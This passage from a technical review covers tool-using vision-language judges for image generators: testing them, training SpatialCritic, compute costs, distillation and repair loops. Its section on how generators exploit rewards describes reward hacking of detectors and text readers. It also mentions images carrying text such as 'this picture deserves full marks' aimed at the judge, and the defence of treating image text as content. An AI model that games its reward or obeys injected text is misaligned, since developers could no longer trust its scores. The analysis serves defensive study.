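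If the verdict doesn't change, the judge may not have used the crop, or it may be unable to make out the sixth finger even in close-up. Khanbayov and Kurban faced the same ambiguity when they tested nine judges of written reasoning by editing images so that the correct verdict flipped. They therefore also tested whether each judge could tell a false statement about the original image from a true one. The typical judge responded to only about half of the edits whose relevant detail it could otherwise make out. On a set of only 22 questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every planted error but scored zero for following the edits. For an image judge, the equivalent check is to show it the crop alone and ask how many fingers there are.

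Khanbayov and Kurban also subtract the share of verdicts that change when they only re-encode the image. Tests of an image judge need the same control, using a re-saved copy of the correct crop, because harmless edits often changed the scores in Khan and colleagues' test. A pairwise judge should also be shown each pair in both orders, since its choice may depend on which image comes first. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge trained with a reward for giving the same answer when the image order is swapped.

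*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. This can show when a judge relies on text, but not when it looks at the whole image and ignores the crop.

The swap also works for other tools. Wang, Peng and colleagues suggest replacing a text reader's output with text from another region, or a detector's box with a shifted one. If a sign reads "OPFN", the developer can have the text reader return "OPEN" and see whether the judge passes the sign. If it does, the judge is using the tool but relying on it too much.

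## Training an image generator on a tool-using judge

Training a generator on a judge's scores favours any image that scores well, including images the judge overrates. A judge that assesses 95% of ordinary images correctly may therefore be less accurate on images from that generator.

SpatialCritic, from October 2026, appears to be the only judge that chooses its own tools and has been used to train an image generator. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Space Right*, built it to check spatial requirements, such as how many objects there are, where they are and which is in front. Image quality is only supporting information in its judgments, so nothing below shows that it catches malformed hands.

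### From prompt to verdict

SpatialCritic usually compares two images made for the same prompt, though it can also score one alone. Suppose the prompt asks for a palm tree that stands nearer the camera than a blue beach umbrella. The judge would then work like this:

1. The VLM splits the prompt into claims: there is a palm tree, there is a beach umbrella, the umbrella is blue, and the tree is closer. It marks the claims it is unsure about in these images.
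2. It plans which tools to call for the doubtful claims.
3. The tools run and return their measurements.
4. The VLM combines the measurements with its own reading of the images and names the better one.

For common relations, a written "skill" specifies which tools to use and how to interpret their output. To check whether a tree or an umbrella is closer, one program outlines both objects, and a depth estimator compares the distances inside the outlines. For unusual requests, the VLM gets a catalogue of tools and plans its own checks. Given "Two of the three dogs face the fountain, but one faces away from it", it locates the dogs and the fountain, estimates which way each one faces and counts the results. SpatialReward, by contrast, follows a fixed routine for each kind of requirement.

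Checking only the doubtful claims saves tool calls, but a claim that the VLM is wrongly sure about never gets checked.

### Pairs with one broken requirement

The judge trains on pairs of images with a known right answer. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a prompt and three variants that each break one requirement, for example by moving an umbrella in front of a tree. In a separate call, it removes prompt pairs that are unclear, physically implausible or not really contradictory. An image generator then draws an image for each prompt in the remaining pairs. Qwen3-VL-235B checks that the images show the intended difference, and people check again. The judge sees both images but only the original prompt.

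Tan and colleagues kept pairs that their starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got wrong without tools. After balancing the categories and removing duplicates, they had 4,389 pairs.

The two images come from different prompts, so they can differ in more than the broken requirement. The correct one is also the highest-scoring of several candidates, so it might look better. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem, because on a test set built the same way, a model that predicts image attractiveness picked the correct one only 51.6% of the time.

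### A penalty for long answers

The judge learns through GRPO. A correct verdict earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an invalid response −1.5. The judge can write 400 tokens for free, and each further token lowers the reward for a correct verdict by 0.00125. A correct verdict that took 800 tokens therefore earns

1 − 0.00125 × (800 − 400) = 0.5

A cap limits the total penalty, so a cap below 0.5 would raise the reward. Without a cap, a correct verdict of 2,000 tokens would earn −1, the same as a wrong one.

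The penalty can have a strong effect when all attempts are correct. Suppose four correct attempts take 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens and receive rewards of 1, 1, 0.875 and 0.75. The standard GRPO calculation turns these small differences into advantages of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. When the judge gets every attempt at a pair right, training therefore pushes it towards shorter answers about as strongly as it pushes it towards correct answers on other pairs. The token count excludes the tools' output, so using a slow tool adds only the few words needed to call it.

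Unlike ARM-Thinker, SpatialCritic gets no bonus for using tools. *CodeV* warns that such bonuses can encourage needless calls on tasks that don't require close search, so it keeps the tool reward near zero on those tasks, apart from penalties for clear misuse such as invalid coordinates. Rewarding only the verdict avoids encouraging needless calls, but it doesn't ensure that the judge bases its verdict on what the tools found.

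### What the tools add to judging

The test set, SpaRW-Eval, has 5,572 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right.

| Judge | Overall | 2D position | Occlusion | Depth | Counting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.9% | 48.1% | 67.7% | 58.3% | 85.3% |
| SpatialCritic 8B, before training | 92.9% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| SpatialCritic 8B, after training | 95.1% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 90.7% | 98.2% |
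| Qwen3-VL-30B | 93.7% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 84.3% | 92.7% |
| SpatialCritic 30B | 95.5% | 91.1% | 78.5% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.4% | 63.3% | 52.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.7% | 97.5% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

With tools, the 8B model rose from chance to about 80% on 2D position and gained 14 points on judging which object hides part of another (occlusion). Some of this gain may come from splitting the prompt into claims and following written guidance. Training then added 1.3 points on position, probably one more pair judged correctly, and nothing on occlusion. It helped more with counting, and it also raised accuracy from 92.6% to 95.6% on 3D poses, which the researchers had left out of the training data. Accuracy on background placement fell from 90.7% to 84.0%.

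The overall figures understate the effect on spatial relations because, judging by the percentages, about 85% of the pairs test object attributes, the presence of objects or 3D poses. On the other ten categories combined, accuracy was roughly 70% for the base model, 88% with tools and 90% after training.

Without SpatialCritic's tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than all of these. It scored about 93% on those ten categories, and its 2D position score was 34 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash's. This suggests that the tools mostly make up for weak perception in a small model, and that a newer model can remove much of the need for them. The 30B model's results are consistent with this, since tools raised its overall accuracy by only 1.8 points and slightly lowered its accuracy on occlusion.

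Tools could still help a strong model. SpatialCritic 30B beat Gemini 3.8 Flash on orientation, 90.2% to 87.0%, and Gemini still missed about one occlusion pair in eight. Tan and colleagues did not give Gemini the tools, so their results don't show whether tools would improve its scores. The test may also underestimate the tools' value, because pairs had to pass a check by Qwen3-VL-235B, which probably removed some of those hardest to judge without tools.

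### Selecting images or training on the verdicts

The simplest use of the judge is best-of-N selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. On SpatialGenEval, a benchmark of 1,230 prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 70.8 without selection and 74.4 when SpatialCritic chose the image. The position score rose from 66.6 to 73.3, but the occlusion score rose only from 59.4 to 60.8. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much larger model, was almost as accurate as SpatialCritic on SpaRW-Eval (94.5%), yet its selections scored only 71.8. Accuracy on pairs with a planted error evidently does not reliably predict how well a judge chooses among ordinary images generated from the same prompt.

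Tan and colleagues also trained two generators with Flow-GRPO, using 24 images for each of 24 prompts at every step. The table shows the average of seven scores from three benchmarks.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | BAGEL |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| GenEval's fixed routine | 51.9 | 77.5 |
| SpatialReward | 77.4 | – |
| GenEval 2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| SpatialCritic | 81.9 | 83.7 |
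| SpatialCritic with ordered prompts | 83.9 | 86.5 |

The last row adds a curriculum, which teaches basic skills before the combinations that depend on them. Occlusion, for example, comes after depth and topology (relations such as one object being inside another). A skill counts as mastered when the generator's running score on it reaches 0.60 after at least 200 assessed images. If the generator keeps failing, training eventually moves on so that one skill can't block the rest. Later reviews test old skills alone and in combination, and any that have slipped get extra training.

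On Stable Diffusion, the judge accounts for 3.5 of the 5.5 points gained and the curriculum for 2.0. On BAGEL, the judge accounts for 0.5 points and the curriculum for 2.8. These shares depend on the baseline. Switching from GenEval 2's reward to SpatialCritic on the same prompts adds only 0.7 points on Stable Diffusion but 3.2 on BAGEL.

The effects of the judge and the curriculum are also hard to separate. The judge's scores determine when a skill counts as mastered, so a worse judge would produce a worse curriculum. The run without a curriculum used GenEval 2's prompts, so part of the last gain may come from the different prompts rather than their order. Tan and colleagues report another comparison that suggests the order helps, but separating the two effects would also require a run that combines the curriculum with another reward.

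Using SpatialCritic to select the best of several generated images worked surprisingly well compared with using it to train the generator. On SpatialGenEval's spatial questions, selection gained about 4 points, while training gained 2 points without the curriculum and 4.5 with it. After training, though, the generator no longer has to make several images for each prompt.

Whether training can achieve more than selection depends on the skill. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval's detector. On counting, colours and prompts for one or two objects, one image from the trained generator was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the original. But on spatial relations, the trained generator got 94% of images right, while the original produced a correct image for only 89% of the prompts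 even with 128 attempts at each.

This kind of gain came late in Zhang and Liu's training runs. After 26,000 images, training helped about as much as one extra attempt per prompt. Success on relation prompts that the original generator had never solved began to rise after 44,000 to 78,000 images, first for objects that had appeared in training. A short run may therefore add little that selecting among several attempts couldn't.

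### Who scored the trained generators

Qwen3-VL-235B scored the images in Tan and colleagues' three benchmarks. It belongs to the same family as SpatialCritic's base model and had also checked the judge's training pairs. If Qwen models share a blind spot, the generator could learn to exploit it and the benchmarks would not reveal it. On SpaRW-Eval, Qwen3-VL-235B also scored well below the judge whose results it was assessing, with 67.1% on 2D position, 68.5% on depth and 70.8% on occlusion.

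Three older models that predict human preferences also gave the trained generators higher scores. This is some evidence that the images did not become less appealing, but such models are poor at checking positions. Tan and colleagues' main results include no human ratings of the trained generators.

The choice of evaluator can reverse a result. Zhou and colleagues trained the same version of Stable Diffusion on SpatialReward and scored it with detectors and other specialist programs. Its GenEval score rose from 0.67 to 0.95, and its score on their own benchmark rose from 0.23 to 0.42. When Tan and colleagues used SpatialReward, their average fell by a point and the score for 2D relations fell from 82.9 to 76.2. Each reward did best when the evaluator resembled it. The two groups also used different training prompts, so the evaluator may not explain the whole difference.

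When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL alone as the reward, without tools, the GenEval score fell to 0.61 and the other score rose only to 0.26. This is stronger evidence that detectors improve training, although both benchmarks favour rewards that use detectors.

The best evidence from human raters comes from a study of a simpler tool, a text reader. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on the text reader's scores, which raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve expert raters then compared images for 100 prompts and rated the trained generator below the original on both aesthetics and image quality. The gain in text accuracy was real, but the text reader could not measure these declines.

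Mao and colleagues improved the result by adding a second reward, for similarity to good reference images. Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, and raters preferred the aesthetics of the new images to those of images from text-only training in 85.3% of comparisons. The aesthetics were still slightly worse than the original generator's.

### How generators exploit tools

No published study appears to report a generator exploiting a judge that chooses its own tools. Generators have exploited fixed tools in several cases, and SpatialCritic uses some of the same kinds of tools.

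A detector rewards objects that are easy to recognize, whether or not they are well formed. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro using the detector Grounding DINO as the reward. Janus-Pro began to make simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre, and often duplicated or distorted them. The researchers then tested the detector on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing artifacts. It scored the clean image higher in 46 pairs, the flawed one higher in 13 and both the same in 143. Because ties are so common, the reward does little to discourage artifacts, and it may encourage them if they make an object easier to detect.

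Hong and colleagues added a second reward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which judges whether the image contains artifacts. They refined its instructions using about 200 images. It then picked the image without artifacts in 161 of the 202 pairs, though they may have used some of these pairs in the refinement. On a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, the larger version of Janus-Pro had a realism score of 0.547 before training, 0.517 after training with the detector reward alone and 0.630 after training with both rewards.

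Text readers have a similar weakness because they often read deformed letters as the intended ones. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that PP-OCRv5, a standard reader, reported none of the deformed characters in its English test, and GPT-5 caught only 15%. A generator trained on such a reader's scores can get a full score for a sign with a broken letter.

Their remedy was a reader trained to mark deformed characters. Half of its reward depends on the wording and the other half on the shapes of the letters:

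shape score = 1 − 5 × (deformed characters / all characters), but never below 0

If one of the eight letters in OPEN LATE is deformed, the shape score is 0.375. An ordinary reader that still recognizes the letter gives the sign a score of 1.

Training FLUX.1-dev on an ordinary reader already raised its average shape score from 0.672 to 0.976, so most letters improved even though the reward didn't measure their shape. Training on the new reader raised the score to 0.988, but the new reader also calculated these scores, which favours the generator trained on it. A benchmark with a different scorer provides more independent evidence. Its text score rose from 0.567 to 0.754 with the ordinary reader and to 0.845 with the new one.

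A generator can also learn a detector's labelling quirks. Stable Diffusion tends to draw "a purple bear" as a toy, which GenEval's detector labels "teddy bear" and rejects. Zhang and Liu compared versions trained with and without a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving far from its original behaviour. The version with the penalty kept drawing toys. The version without it drew a purple animal that the detector accepted, but every image had the same pale background, and different attempts at a prompt looked nearly identical. GenEval's average score did not reflect this change, as it was about the same for both versions (0.91 and 0.92).

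This may help explain why GenEval's routine lowered Tan and colleagues' average to 51.9. Tan and colleagues blame inaccurate rewards and training prompts that skip the basics. The strength of the KL penalty and the length of training could also matter, since aesthetics fell only slightly, from 5.39 to 5.23, when Zhou and colleagues trained on a detector-based reward with a KL penalty. But the penalty also limits what the generator can learn. In Mao and colleagues' tests, it reduced text accuracy from 0.91 to 0.80.

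Some exploits can be detected only by comparing images. Ban and colleagues found that their generator drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. This drift is hard to spot in a single image, so their check compares the image with one that an unchanged copy of the generator made for the same prompt.

An image could also trick a judge that reads text more directly, by containing words such as "this picture deserves full marks". *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a generator trained on a VLM judge instructed to treat all text in images "as content, never as instructions". A tool-using judge needs the same protection for the output of its text reader, because that output enters the conversation as ordinary text.

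A developer can check for exploits during training by also scoring a fixed set of good reference images. Mao and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when the generator's images start to earn a higher average reward than the references. If the reward is a model of human preferences, they then retrain it to prefer the references. A detector or text reader with fixed rules can't be retrained this way, so the developer would have to add another reward or stop training.

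## The time and computing cost of a slow judge during training

Extra checks can make a judge harder to exploit, but they also make it slower. The delay matters most in online reinforcement learning, where the judge scores every image the generator makes.

### Where the generator waits

Each training step has four stages:

1. The generator makes a group of images for each prompt in a batch.
2. The judge scores them.
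3. A program compares the scores within each group and turns them into advantages.
4. The program updates the generator, which then starts on the next batch.

The training program can't calculate any image's advantage until it has the scores for the whole group. In the simplest setup, the generator also waits for the update before it makes more images, so one slow score can delay the whole training run.

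Tan and colleagues used 24 prompts with 24 images each, or 576 images per step. Scoring each image once takes 576 verdicts. Comparing every pair of images within a prompt takes 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 verdicts per prompt, or 6,624 per step. The table shows the waiting time with 16 judges running in parallel, at speeds that are assumed rather than measured.

| Assumed time per verdict | 576 single scores | 6,624 comparisons |
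|---|---:|---:|
| 1 second | 36 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 6 minutes | 69 minutes |

Over 1,000 steps, the wait adds up to 10 hours in the fastest case and 48 days in the slowest.

A pairwise judge needs only 576 verdicts if it compares each image with one fixed reference image for the same prompt instead of comparing every pair. Smaller groups also reduce the number of comparisons, since a group of eight contains 28 pairs and a group of two contains one. *DiffusionART* (2026), a training method tested on video generators, worked about as well with groups of two as with groups of eight. Over 400 steps, the smaller groups took 261 GPU-hours instead of 883, mainly because the generator made a quarter as many videos. Other training methods may depend more on large groups.

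### Measured times and prices

Judges that return only a score are fast. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) measured 1.75 seconds to generate an image on an A100 GPU and 0.04 seconds for a VLM to score it. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports 0.089 seconds for HPSv3, a judge of about 7 billion parameters that predicts human preferences. The paper's own judge takes 0.154 seconds on a finished image but 0.054 seconds on the generator's latents, the compressed form that the generator produces before converting it to pixels. Scoring latents requires the judge and generator to use the same kind, and a crop or text-reading tool would still need the pixels.

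At 1.75 seconds per image, 16 GPUs would generate 576 images in about 63 seconds. If the judge also ran on 16 GPUs, one that takes 0.04 seconds per image would add less than two seconds, while one that takes 10 seconds per image would take almost six times as long as the generator.

Published work on tool-using image judges doesn't seem to report how many seconds a verdict takes. Tan and colleagues report relative times. In one of their examples, training cut SpatialCritic's output from 67 to 49 tokens and its running time by 35%.

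A slow judge can easily take up more computing time than any other part of training. *ReCAST* (2026) reports about 37 GPU-hours for a training run with a text reader as the reward and 59 for one with GenEval. If each 10-second verdict occupied a whole GPU, 37 GPU-hours would be enough for only about 13,300 verdicts, or 23 steps of 576 images. But a GPU can process several requests at once, so the developer should measure how many verdicts it completes per hour as well as how long each one takes. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) splits the GPU-hours of each step into generation, scoring and updating. A developer could use the same breakdown to decide whether a faster judge is worth the effort.

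When the judge is a commercial model, the number of requests determines the price. *Lens* used 48 prompts per step and 24 images per prompt for 180 steps, or 207,360 images in total. GPT-4.1-mini checked up to 11 criteria per image. At one request per criterion, that is up to about 2.3 million requests, which would cost about $2,300 if each request cost a tenth of a cent.

Idle GPUs cost money too. If a judge that took 10 seconds per image had scored each *Lens* image once, running on 16 machines, the 64 training GPUs would have waited 12 minutes per step, or about 2,300 GPU-hours over the run. That is about 1% of the 192,000 GPU-hours *Lens* needed overall, so the wait may be acceptable to a developer who has trained a generator from scratch. For someone making a small adjustment to an existing generator, the wait could cost more than the rest of the project.

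### Teaching a fast judge to copy a slow one

A developer can run the slow judge before generator training and teach a faster model to reproduce its scores, which is called distillation. Jin and colleagues did this with Z-Reward. Their slow judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that writes an analysis before scoring an image. The faster model has 9 billion parameters and returns a score immediately. Both score prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility separately.

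The teacher learned from human scores on a scale from 1 to 5. It wrote several analyses of each image, and after each one a program calculated its probability-weighted, or expected, score. The basic reward was

1 − |expected score − human score| / 4

An expected score of 3.5 for an image that people gave a 4 received a reward of 0.875. A second reward measured how closely the gap between the expected scores of two images for the same prompt matched the gap between their human scores. The researchers also trained the teacher directly to give the human score a higher probability.

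The student then received the same prompts and images without the analyses and learned to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher's analysis led it to assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, the student learned to produce those probabilities straight away.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with people about which of two images was better. The last column includes only pairs whose human scores differed by more than half a point.

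| Judge | Writes an analysis | All pairs | Clearer pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 27B, untrained | No | 74.4% | 95.4% |
| 27B, teacher | Yes | 89.6% | 98.9% |
| 9B, untrained | No | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| 9B, trained on human scores | No | 74.6% | 84.0% |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | Yes | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| 9B, student | No | 88.6% | 98.0% |

The student scored about one percentage point below the teacher. It also beat the 9B model that wrote its own analyses. Those analyses averaged about 750 tokens, while the student outputs a single token. Because models generate tokens one at a time, the shorter output should save most of the time per verdict, although the student still has to process the image.

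Jin and colleagues tested overall preferences on their own annotated images, so the loss on malformed hands may be larger than the small one they measured. The student also gives no reasons, so it is less useful for repairing images. Distilling a judge that zooms could lose more, because the student gets only the whole image and can't reproduce a verdict that depends on details missing from its image tokens. ZwZ-8B's results suggest that some of the benefit of zooming can survive, since that model learned from close-ups but processes each image only once.

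Another advantage of the student's score over a written analysis or a series of tool calls is that a program can calculate how small changes to the image would raise the score. The program can then train the generator directly on that information, without comparing groups of images. Jin and colleagues trained a generator this way and had annotators compare its images with the original generator's on 400 prompts. The share of prompts on which annotators preferred the trained generator was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they preferred the original. They didn't train a generator on the teacher's scores, so the effect of the student's lower accuracy on the generator is unknown.

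### Stopping after the first word

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study, also trained a judge on written reasons but didn't have it write any during generator training. The judge sees two images and answers whether the second is better. The reward is the probability it gives to "yes".

Some of the judge's training examples gave the reasons first, and others gave the verdict first. The researchers used the verdict-first format during generator training because it is faster, as the program needs only the judge's first word. This means no written analysis can influence the verdict. Adding reasons to the judge's training still improved the generator. Human evaluators checked whether images from Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's image generator, showed what the prompts asked for, and its prompt-alignment score rose from 81.6 to 83.6. The study does not compare this with a judge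 that writes its reasons first, so it is unclear what the shortcut loses.

The generator made the reference images before this training began. The judge compared several candidates for each prompt and kept the best. The trained generator scored 83.6 when the references were the two best of 16 candidates and 80.6 when they were the two worst. Comparing every pair of the 16 would take 120 verdicts per prompt, but the developer has to do it only once.

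Comparing images with references worked slightly better than scoring them alone. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gain was 1.4 points for FLUX.1-dev and 0.6 for Seedream 3.0.

A smaller judge is cheaper as well, but the loss depends on the generator.

| Judge used in training | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 8B | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 73.6 | 84.8 |

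The 1B judge improved FLUX more than half as much as the 26B judge did, but it improved Seedream less than a tenth as much. A small judge may be good enough for a weaker generator but stop being useful as the generator improves. These scores measure agreement with the prompt, so they don't show how small judges handle artifacts.

*Lens* sent GPT-4.1-mini a separate request for each criterion. The requests don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time, within the provider's limits. But a score of 1 or 0 doesn't show the model's uncertainty, which RewardDance's probability of "yes" preserves.

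In *Lens*, one criterion covers all structural flaws, from distorted parts to floating objects, so a malformed hand would lower a plain average of 11 criteria by only 0.09. Asking about hands separately would add one request per image.

### Looking closer only when in doubt

A judge can also save its slow checks for images that seem to need them. Suppose every image gets a one-second look and 10% also get a 10-second inspection. With 16 judges sharing the work evenly, 576 images would take about 72 seconds, compared with 6 minutes if every image got the 10-second inspection.

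Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VisionThink*, trained a model to start with a copy of the image at half the width and height, which takes a quarter of the tokens. The model then answers or requests the original. If it requests the original for a share p of images, the average number of image tokens, relative to always using the original, is

0.25 + p

VisionThink gives the model a small version of each image and lets it request the original, which saves tokens only if it requests fewer than 75% of the originals. Across nine benchmarks, it used about 51% of the tokens, which implies that it requested roughly a quarter of the originals. Its average performance was 101% of the starting model's, compared with 92% when the starting model received only the small images. On the document-reading test DocVQA, it was more than twice as fast as a comparable full-resolution model. On the chart-reading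 test ChartQA, it was slower because it usually had to process both versions of the image.

The model needed a carefully designed reward to learn when to request the original image. Without a penalty for requesting it, the model always did. With a penalty of 0.1 on every correct answer that used the original, the model stopped requesting it, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the small image. Yang and colleagues instead based the penalty on how many of the correct answers to a question came from the small image alone. If fewer than 20% did, they deducted 0.1 for answering without the original. Otherwise, they deducted 0.1 for requesting it.

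Shrinking the image can hide flaws from the judge. A hand that takes up 9 tokens in the original takes up only about 2 in the small copy, where a sixth finger may disappear without triggering a closer look. It would be safer to have a detector trigger that look whenever it finds a hand than to leave the decision to the judge.

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), who worked on a model that called tools too often, argue in *Act Wisely* that a small penalty for tool use has little effect when it is part of the same reward as accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each attempt gets a bonus of 0.1 / (calls + 1). Two attempts are right and two are wrong, and in each pair one makes no calls and the other makes three. GRPO gives the correct attempt with no calls an advantage of +1.07 and the correct attempt with three calls +0.92. That difference of 0.15 is small compared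 with the difference of about 2 between right and wrong attempts.

The method compares tool use separately, and only among correct attempts, so wrong attempts get no credit for being quick. With the chosen weight of 0.15, the difference in this example doubles to 0.30. The share of tool use fell from 98% with ordinary GRPO to 2%, and accuracy on V\* rose from 88.7% to 91.1%. The weight needs tuning, though, because accuracy fell to 87.4% at a weight of 0.20.

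These results come from question-answering tasks, where the model can often tell what it needs to examine. A judge that learns to skip tools could also skip the one crop that would have shown a flaw. Developers should therefore measure recall on small flaws, as well as average accuracy, before and after such training.

### Working in parallel and auditing a sample

Judges on separate GPUs can start scoring images from the first prompts while the generator is still working on the rest. In the earlier example, generation takes 63 seconds and a one-second judge takes 36, so overlapping them could cut the total from 99 seconds to little more than 63. With a 10-second judge, the total falls only from 423 seconds to a little over 360. Overlap can save most of the judging time only if the judge is faster than the generator.

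The generator could also start the next batch before the verdicts on the previous one arrive. This keeps the GPUs busy, but the verdicts are then for images from an older version of the generator. A lag of one step probably matters little. With a long lag, training could make changes that no longer suit the current version.

Another option is to have a fast judge score every image and the slow judge audit a few. Auditing one image per prompt, or 24 per step, would take 20 seconds with 16 slow judges running in parallel at ten seconds per image. If the fast judge overlooked a flaw in 10% of images, a random sample of 24 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. If the flaw were in 1% of images, the chance would be 21% in one step and 91% over ten steps. Some of the audits should go to the highest-scoring images, where exploits are most likely to appear.

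An audit can show that the fast judge has become unreliable, but it doesn't correct the rewards of images the slow judge hasn't checked. The program also shouldn't replace only the audited image's score, because if the slow judge is stricter, that image would be at a disadvantage in its group merely because it was audited.

### Failed and inconsistent verdicts

GRPO compares each image with the others in its group, so one faulty score changes the advantages of the whole group. Suppose four images deserve scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2, but the judge times out on the best one.

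| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deserved score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct advantage | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Advantage if the timeout counts as 0 | −1.63 | +0.82 | +0.82 | 0 |
| Advantage if the program leaves A out | – | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

If the timeout counts as zero, training discourages the best image and no longer discourages the worst. Excluding the timeout does much less harm, although B and C then get more encouragement than they deserve. *Found-RL* (2026), a system for training driving agents with advice from a VLM, marks whether each reply is available so training can ignore missing ones. An image judge needs a similar marker, and its tools need to report "no hand found" and "the detector crashed" as different results.

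Timeouts may also be more common for some images than others. A crowded street requires more crops and tool calls than a portrait, so scoring timeouts as zero would teach the generator to avoid crowds. Even leaving these images out would mean the generator learns less from crowded scenes. The program should retry failed verdicts and drop the whole group if too few succeed. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how SpatialCritic handles temporary tool failures or missing outputs.

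Random variation in the judge's scores causes a different problem. Suppose four images all deserve a 3, but the judge happens to give the last one a 4. The advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last, which is more than the best image received in the correct comparison above. These advantages would be the same if the last score were 3.01, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores within the group.

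DiffusionNFT, the training method that *Lens* used, avoids this last effect. It also subtracts the group's average score, but it typically divides by the spread of scores across all prompts, so a difference of 0.01 stays small. With GRPO, a program could skip groups whose scores differ by less than the judge's scores vary when it assesses the same image twice. Averaging four verdicts per image would halve independent random errors but take four times as much computing. A direct scorer avoids the variation that comes from writing a different analysis each time.

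Random variation between a judge's analyses widens the spread of rewards, so a wide spread is not always a good sign. *Think Before You Score* reports that after 300 steps of training an image editor, the spread within groups had fallen by 15% with its reasoning judge, TRM, and by 51% with EditScore-72B, a larger judge. The paper argues that the wider spread gives training more information, and Wu and colleagues interpret a similar pattern as resistance to exploits. Scoring the same images again would show how much of the spread is noise.

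### When to keep the slow judge out of training

A slow judge is easier to use when no generator is waiting for its scores. A judge that filters training data can run overnight, and the program can retry a failed verdict without affecting other images. For evaluation, 16 copies of a judge running in parallel, each taking ten seconds per image, can score 1,000 images in about 10 minutes. This adds little time if the developer evaluates only once every few hundred steps.

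Whether training a generator takes less computation than picking the best of several images depends on how many prompts the generator will serve. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* estimates that picking the best of 16 images takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, 16.4 times as long as making one image with a trained generator. A training run of 2,000 GPU-hours would therefore save computation only after about 267,000 prompts. With a newer training method that takes about 90 hours on faster GPUs, that number falls to about 36,000.

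These figures assume a judge that takes 0.04 seconds per image. With a 10-second judge, scoring 16 images would add 160 seconds per prompt, though the developer could cut that to about 40 by having a fast judge pick four finalists first. Training on the slow judge for 1,000 steps, with 576 images per step, would take 576,000 verdicts, enough to choose the best of 16 images for 36,000 prompts. For a few hundred posters or product pictures, choosing the best of 16 clearly takes less judging time than training.

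Selection may also improve image quality less than training does. Wu and colleagues used the 26B judge to discard weak images while Seedream 3.0 was still generating them, which raised the generator's prompt-alignment score by 6.4 points without training. Training the generator on the same judge raised the score by 10.7 points.

A slow judge makes most sense as a training reward when faster judges miss the target flaw and distilled versions of the slow judge miss it too. A generator trained this way may have learned to exploit the slow judge, so the final evaluation needs a different judge or human raters.

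## Using the judge to find and repair flaws

Training a generator changes every image it makes afterward, but a developer can also repair images one at a time without changing the generator. In this verify-and-edit loop, a judge finds flaws, an editing model repairs them, and the judge checks the result.

### The steps of the loop

Suppose a picture shows a barista whose raised hand has six fingers. A typical loop would go like this:

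1. The judge decides whether the picture has a flaw. If it finds none, the loop ends.
2. It locates the flaw with a box or a mask, which marks the pixels that the editor may change.
3. It describes the flaw, for example "the raised hand has six fingers instead of five".
4. An inpainting model repaints the masked pixels, or a general editor redraws the picture from a rewritten instruction.
5. The judge checks the new picture.
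6. The loop stops, tries again or undoes the edit.

A mask can protect the rest of the picture, but the repair fails if the mask misses the flaw. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *GenShield* that inpainting also often leaves seams around the repainted region. Rewriting the instruction needs no mask but lets the editor change any part of the picture.

The idea goes back to at least 2023, when Idea2Img had GPT-4V revise the prompts given to an image generator. SLD, another early system, used mismatches between image and prompt to change how the generator drew the next version. In their survey *Agentic Visual Generation*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) class SLD with systems in which an observed result changes a later action. By that standard, even a long chain of tools is not a loop if it runs the same way whatever the picture looks like.

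### Repainting marked regions

*Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that finds and repairs distorted regions of an image. A model trained for the task reads the image and its prompt and maps the distortion, giving each pixel a value from 0 to 1 for how distorted it looks. A program turns the high values into masks and widens them slightly. A VLM then names and describes the defect in each region, and another component chooses an editing tool and instructs it. These steps repeat until nothing on the map exceeds a threshold, which takes two or three rounds. The paper doesn't report how much each round improves the image.

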